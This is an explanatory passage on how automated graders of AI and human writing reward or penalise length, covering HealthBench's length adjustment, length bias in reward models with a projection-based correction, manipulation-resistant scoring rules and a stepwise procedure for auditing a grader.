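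A correction can be small because the graders give length little weight or because a system's answers are already close to the common length, here 1,240 words. Suppose the score rises by 0.05 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the word count. A system that typically writes 1,500 words would lose 0.05 × ln(1500/1240), or about 0.01, while one that typically writes 5,000 would lose 0.07. Length and score had a rank correlation of only 0.19 in this study, so the graders probably didn't reward length much. Either way, length can't plausibly explain why the new assistant scored 0.80 and a comparable system 0.62. Other studies still need this check, because Guha Neogi and colleagues learned that the correction was small only by calculating it.

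### A fixed charge for length

OpenAI adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, which tests how well AI systems answer questions about health. Under the rule in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), an answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter.

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had an unadjusted score of 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764 characters. That is 236 below the neutral length, so it gains 236 ÷ 500 × 2.99, or 1.4 points, for an adjusted score of 57.0. The adjustment is linear in length, so applying it to the average length gives the same result as adjusting each answer and then averaging.

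| System | Average length in characters | Unadjusted score | Charge or bonus | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | −5.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | −13.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | −1.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | +1.4 | 57.0 |

Of the eight systems OpenAI compared, GPT-5.1 scored highest before the adjustment for length and lowest after it. Terra led Sol by 3.1 points before the adjustment, and the two tied after it. Because the adjustment changes the ranking this much, its size has to be about right.

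OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says the company estimated the length penalty by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how their scores changed with length. This is better than comparing different systems, because the same model produces both the long and the short answers. But a model set to write more also includes more useful information, and OpenAI acknowledges that this can make longer answers better. The penalty therefore cancels the usual benefit of writing more, including the part that comes from real content. A longer answer raises a system's score only if its extra text is more valuable than these models' extra text usually was.

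The right length penalty also varies from test to test. Other versions of HealthBench use the same neutral length, but the penalty per 500 characters is 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. An organisation that borrowed a penalty from another test could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by estimating its own penalty. For each type of task, it sets the neutral length at the median length of the tested systems' answers, which is 1,151 characters for its standardised cases.

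### How people and developers might respond to a charge

Developers have begun to take the length penalty into account. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical AI system whose answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 4,383 characters. Its developers added instructions to cut introductions and filler, but never to drop doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses. The average fell to 2,789 characters and the score improved. If the shorter answers had met the same criteria as the longer ones, the smaller penalty alone would have raised the score by about 4.7 points.

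The same system scored lowest on answers shorter than 2,000 characters, averaging 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The developers attributed the low scores to missing content. The system may also have given short answers to questions that were difficult for it, so brevity may not explain the whole gap. The result still suggests that graders should not treat shorter answers as better.

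Some developers don't tailor their models' answers to the length penalty. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores for a model whose training didn't explicitly limit length. Its answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters, and the penalty lowered its score by about 16 points. OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in its own models' prompts, so they can't respond to it while answering.

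These tests grade AI answers, and nobody appears to have tried such a length penalty on paid human writers. A writer who knew the rule would have a reason to leave out anything that added fewer points than its length took away, starting with content the rubric doesn't mention. At HealthBench's rate, a 150-character warning loses 0.9 points for its length. If the rubric gives only half a point for it, the writer scores higher by leaving it out, even if a reader would have wanted it.

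The bonus for short answers makes this worse. Taken literally, the rule would give an empty HealthBench answer about 12 points. A length penalty for human writers should therefore start only above a reasonable length, with no bonus for shorter answers. The grader could also require certain content before it considers length. The clinical reasoning test does something similar by giving zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, however short it is.

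### Removing length from inside the grader

A fixed length penalty can also do harm when the grader already favors short answers, as some of the reward models that developers use in training do. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five such reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a wrong answer and a right one of similar length, averaging 184 and 171 words, and then expand the right answer to about 477 words on average.

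A grader of correctness should choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often, whether the right answer is long or short. All five reward models failed this test. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the right answer when it was the longer one. It would have looked accurate in a test that used only long right answers. Several newer models sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

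Suppose one of these newer models gives 5.0 points to a right answer of 477 words and 5.2 to a wrong answer of 184 words. Deducting 0.1 points per 100 words would widen the wrong answer's lead from 0.2 points to about 0.5.

Fein and colleagues instead removed the information about length that the reward model uses. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before calculating a score. The researchers averaged these lists for the long right answers and again for the short right answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, along which the lists change as answers get wordier. If h is the list for a new answer and p has a length of 1, the corrected list is

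h − (p·h)p

where p·h measures how far h extends in the direction of p. For instance, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected list is (0, 4). The reward model then calculates its score from what is left. Because the method removes whatever effect this direction had, it can correct a preference for long answers or for short ones.

The correction narrowed the gaps in the mathematics test without making the models worse at judging short answers. On a broader set of questions, the correlation between length and the oldest model's scores fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The practical benefit was also small. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, they chose a correct one 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1% before the correction.

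This remedy requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer who sends texts to ChatGPT can't use it. It also removes only one weakness. All five reward models preferred wrong answers stated plainly to the same wrong answers stated with doubt. A writer who no longer gained from padding might try to sound more certain instead.

### Allowing for gaming in advance

Most of these corrections rely on existing texts and become less reliable once writers adapt. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, a later version of *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) account for this adaptation from the start. They estimate how much effort each kind of manipulation takes, and use those estimates to choose the weights that should predict best after people have responded to the rule, instead of those that fit the original data best.

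An experiment in Nairobi, Kenya, compared ordinary scoring rules with rules designed to withstand manipulation. According to the AEA RCT Registry, which records the designs of economics experiments, participants installed an app called "Sensing" on their smartphones. Each week, they received a message inviting them to take part in a challenge that used one of the two kinds of rule. The manipulation-proof rules outperformed the ordinary ones.

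Unlike the adjustments to AI leaderboards, this method has been tested on people who had a reason to game the rule. It is also meant to work when everyone knows the rule, so an organisation wouldn't have to keep its scoring secret. But the test looked at changes in how participants used their phones rather than how they wrote.

To apply the method to writing, researchers could pay people to raise their word counts in one task and to include more relevant details in another, then measure how much they added in each. If people could add words easily but found details much harder to fake, the grader would rely more on details. Frankel and Kartik advise giving length less weight than its predictive value suggests, and this method would estimate from people's behaviour how much less. The estimates would need updating as writing tools change, because pasting a long caption from ChatGPT takes much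 less effort than typing one.

### A procedure for testing a grader

No single correction suits every grader, so an organisation has to find out how its own grader treats length. The following steps combine methods from the studies of captions, padding and AI systems. Nobody has tested the whole sequence with human workers.

| Step | Tests involving people's writing |
|---|---|
| Measure the length weight on local work | Yes, with paid caption writers |
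| Add and remove padding | Only with students' answers, which researchers lengthened themselves |
| Have people audit a sample | People graded all the captions, but nobody tested whether an audit changes how workers write |
| Measure again after writers adapt | Not with paid writers; Pearson repeatedly updated its template detector for language-test candidates |

The organisation should measure the length weight on texts its own writers produced for the task, using the exact prompt it plans to grade with. In the earlier tests, changing the prompt alone changed how models treated filler. The organisation should also estimate the weight separately for each criterion and type of task, as the exception for Arena's search leaderboard suggests. A positive weight doesn't yet justify penalising length, because the longer texts may be better.

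To check whether length misleads a grader, an editor can repeat the filler and truncation tests on a sample of the texts, making one copy of each with filler added and another with some needed content removed. The filler should resemble what writers might add, including stock sentences, which worked best in the test of interpersonal skills. If the grader compares texts in pairs, 200 pairs would usually reveal a 60–40 preference for the padded version, but 50 pairs would often miss it.

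If padding doesn't raise scores, the organisation can leave the scores alone and tell its writers that padding doesn't help. Goergen and colleagues found that challenging people's beliefs about an algorithm changed how they presented themselves to it, and challenging writers' beliefs about length might similarly change how they write. If padding does raise scores, a tighter limit or a clearer rubric is easier to explain to workers than a statistical adjustment. A length penalty makes sense only if the grader favours long texts, and the organisation can use the editor's shortened copies to check whether the penalty is so large that leaving out content raises scores.

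For the audit, people should score a random sample of texts without seeing the machine's scores. Guha Neogi and colleagues had two researchers grade 36 answers, or 12.5% of those from the two systems they compared. This was enough to check general agreement but not to give more than a rough idea of any effect of length. A more useful sample would include plenty of very short and very long texts. The organisation can subtract the human score from the machine's score for each text and see whether the difference grows with length. If it does, the machine gives more credit than people do for length or for something that tends to increase with it.

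Length can mislead people too, so the sample should include some of the padded copies among the originals. Each auditor should see only one version of a text, since anyone who sees both will notice the padding. If people and the machine both give the padded copies higher marks, their agreement doesn't show that the machine grades well.

The last step is to repeat the measurements after writers have had time to learn what the grader rewards. The organisation should keep a set of the original texts and grade them again at the same time. If their scores have changed, the grader has changed, perhaps because the model's developer has released a new version. If only the new texts differ, the writers have probably adapted, or different people are now doing the writing. Following the same writers over time would distinguish these two explanations.
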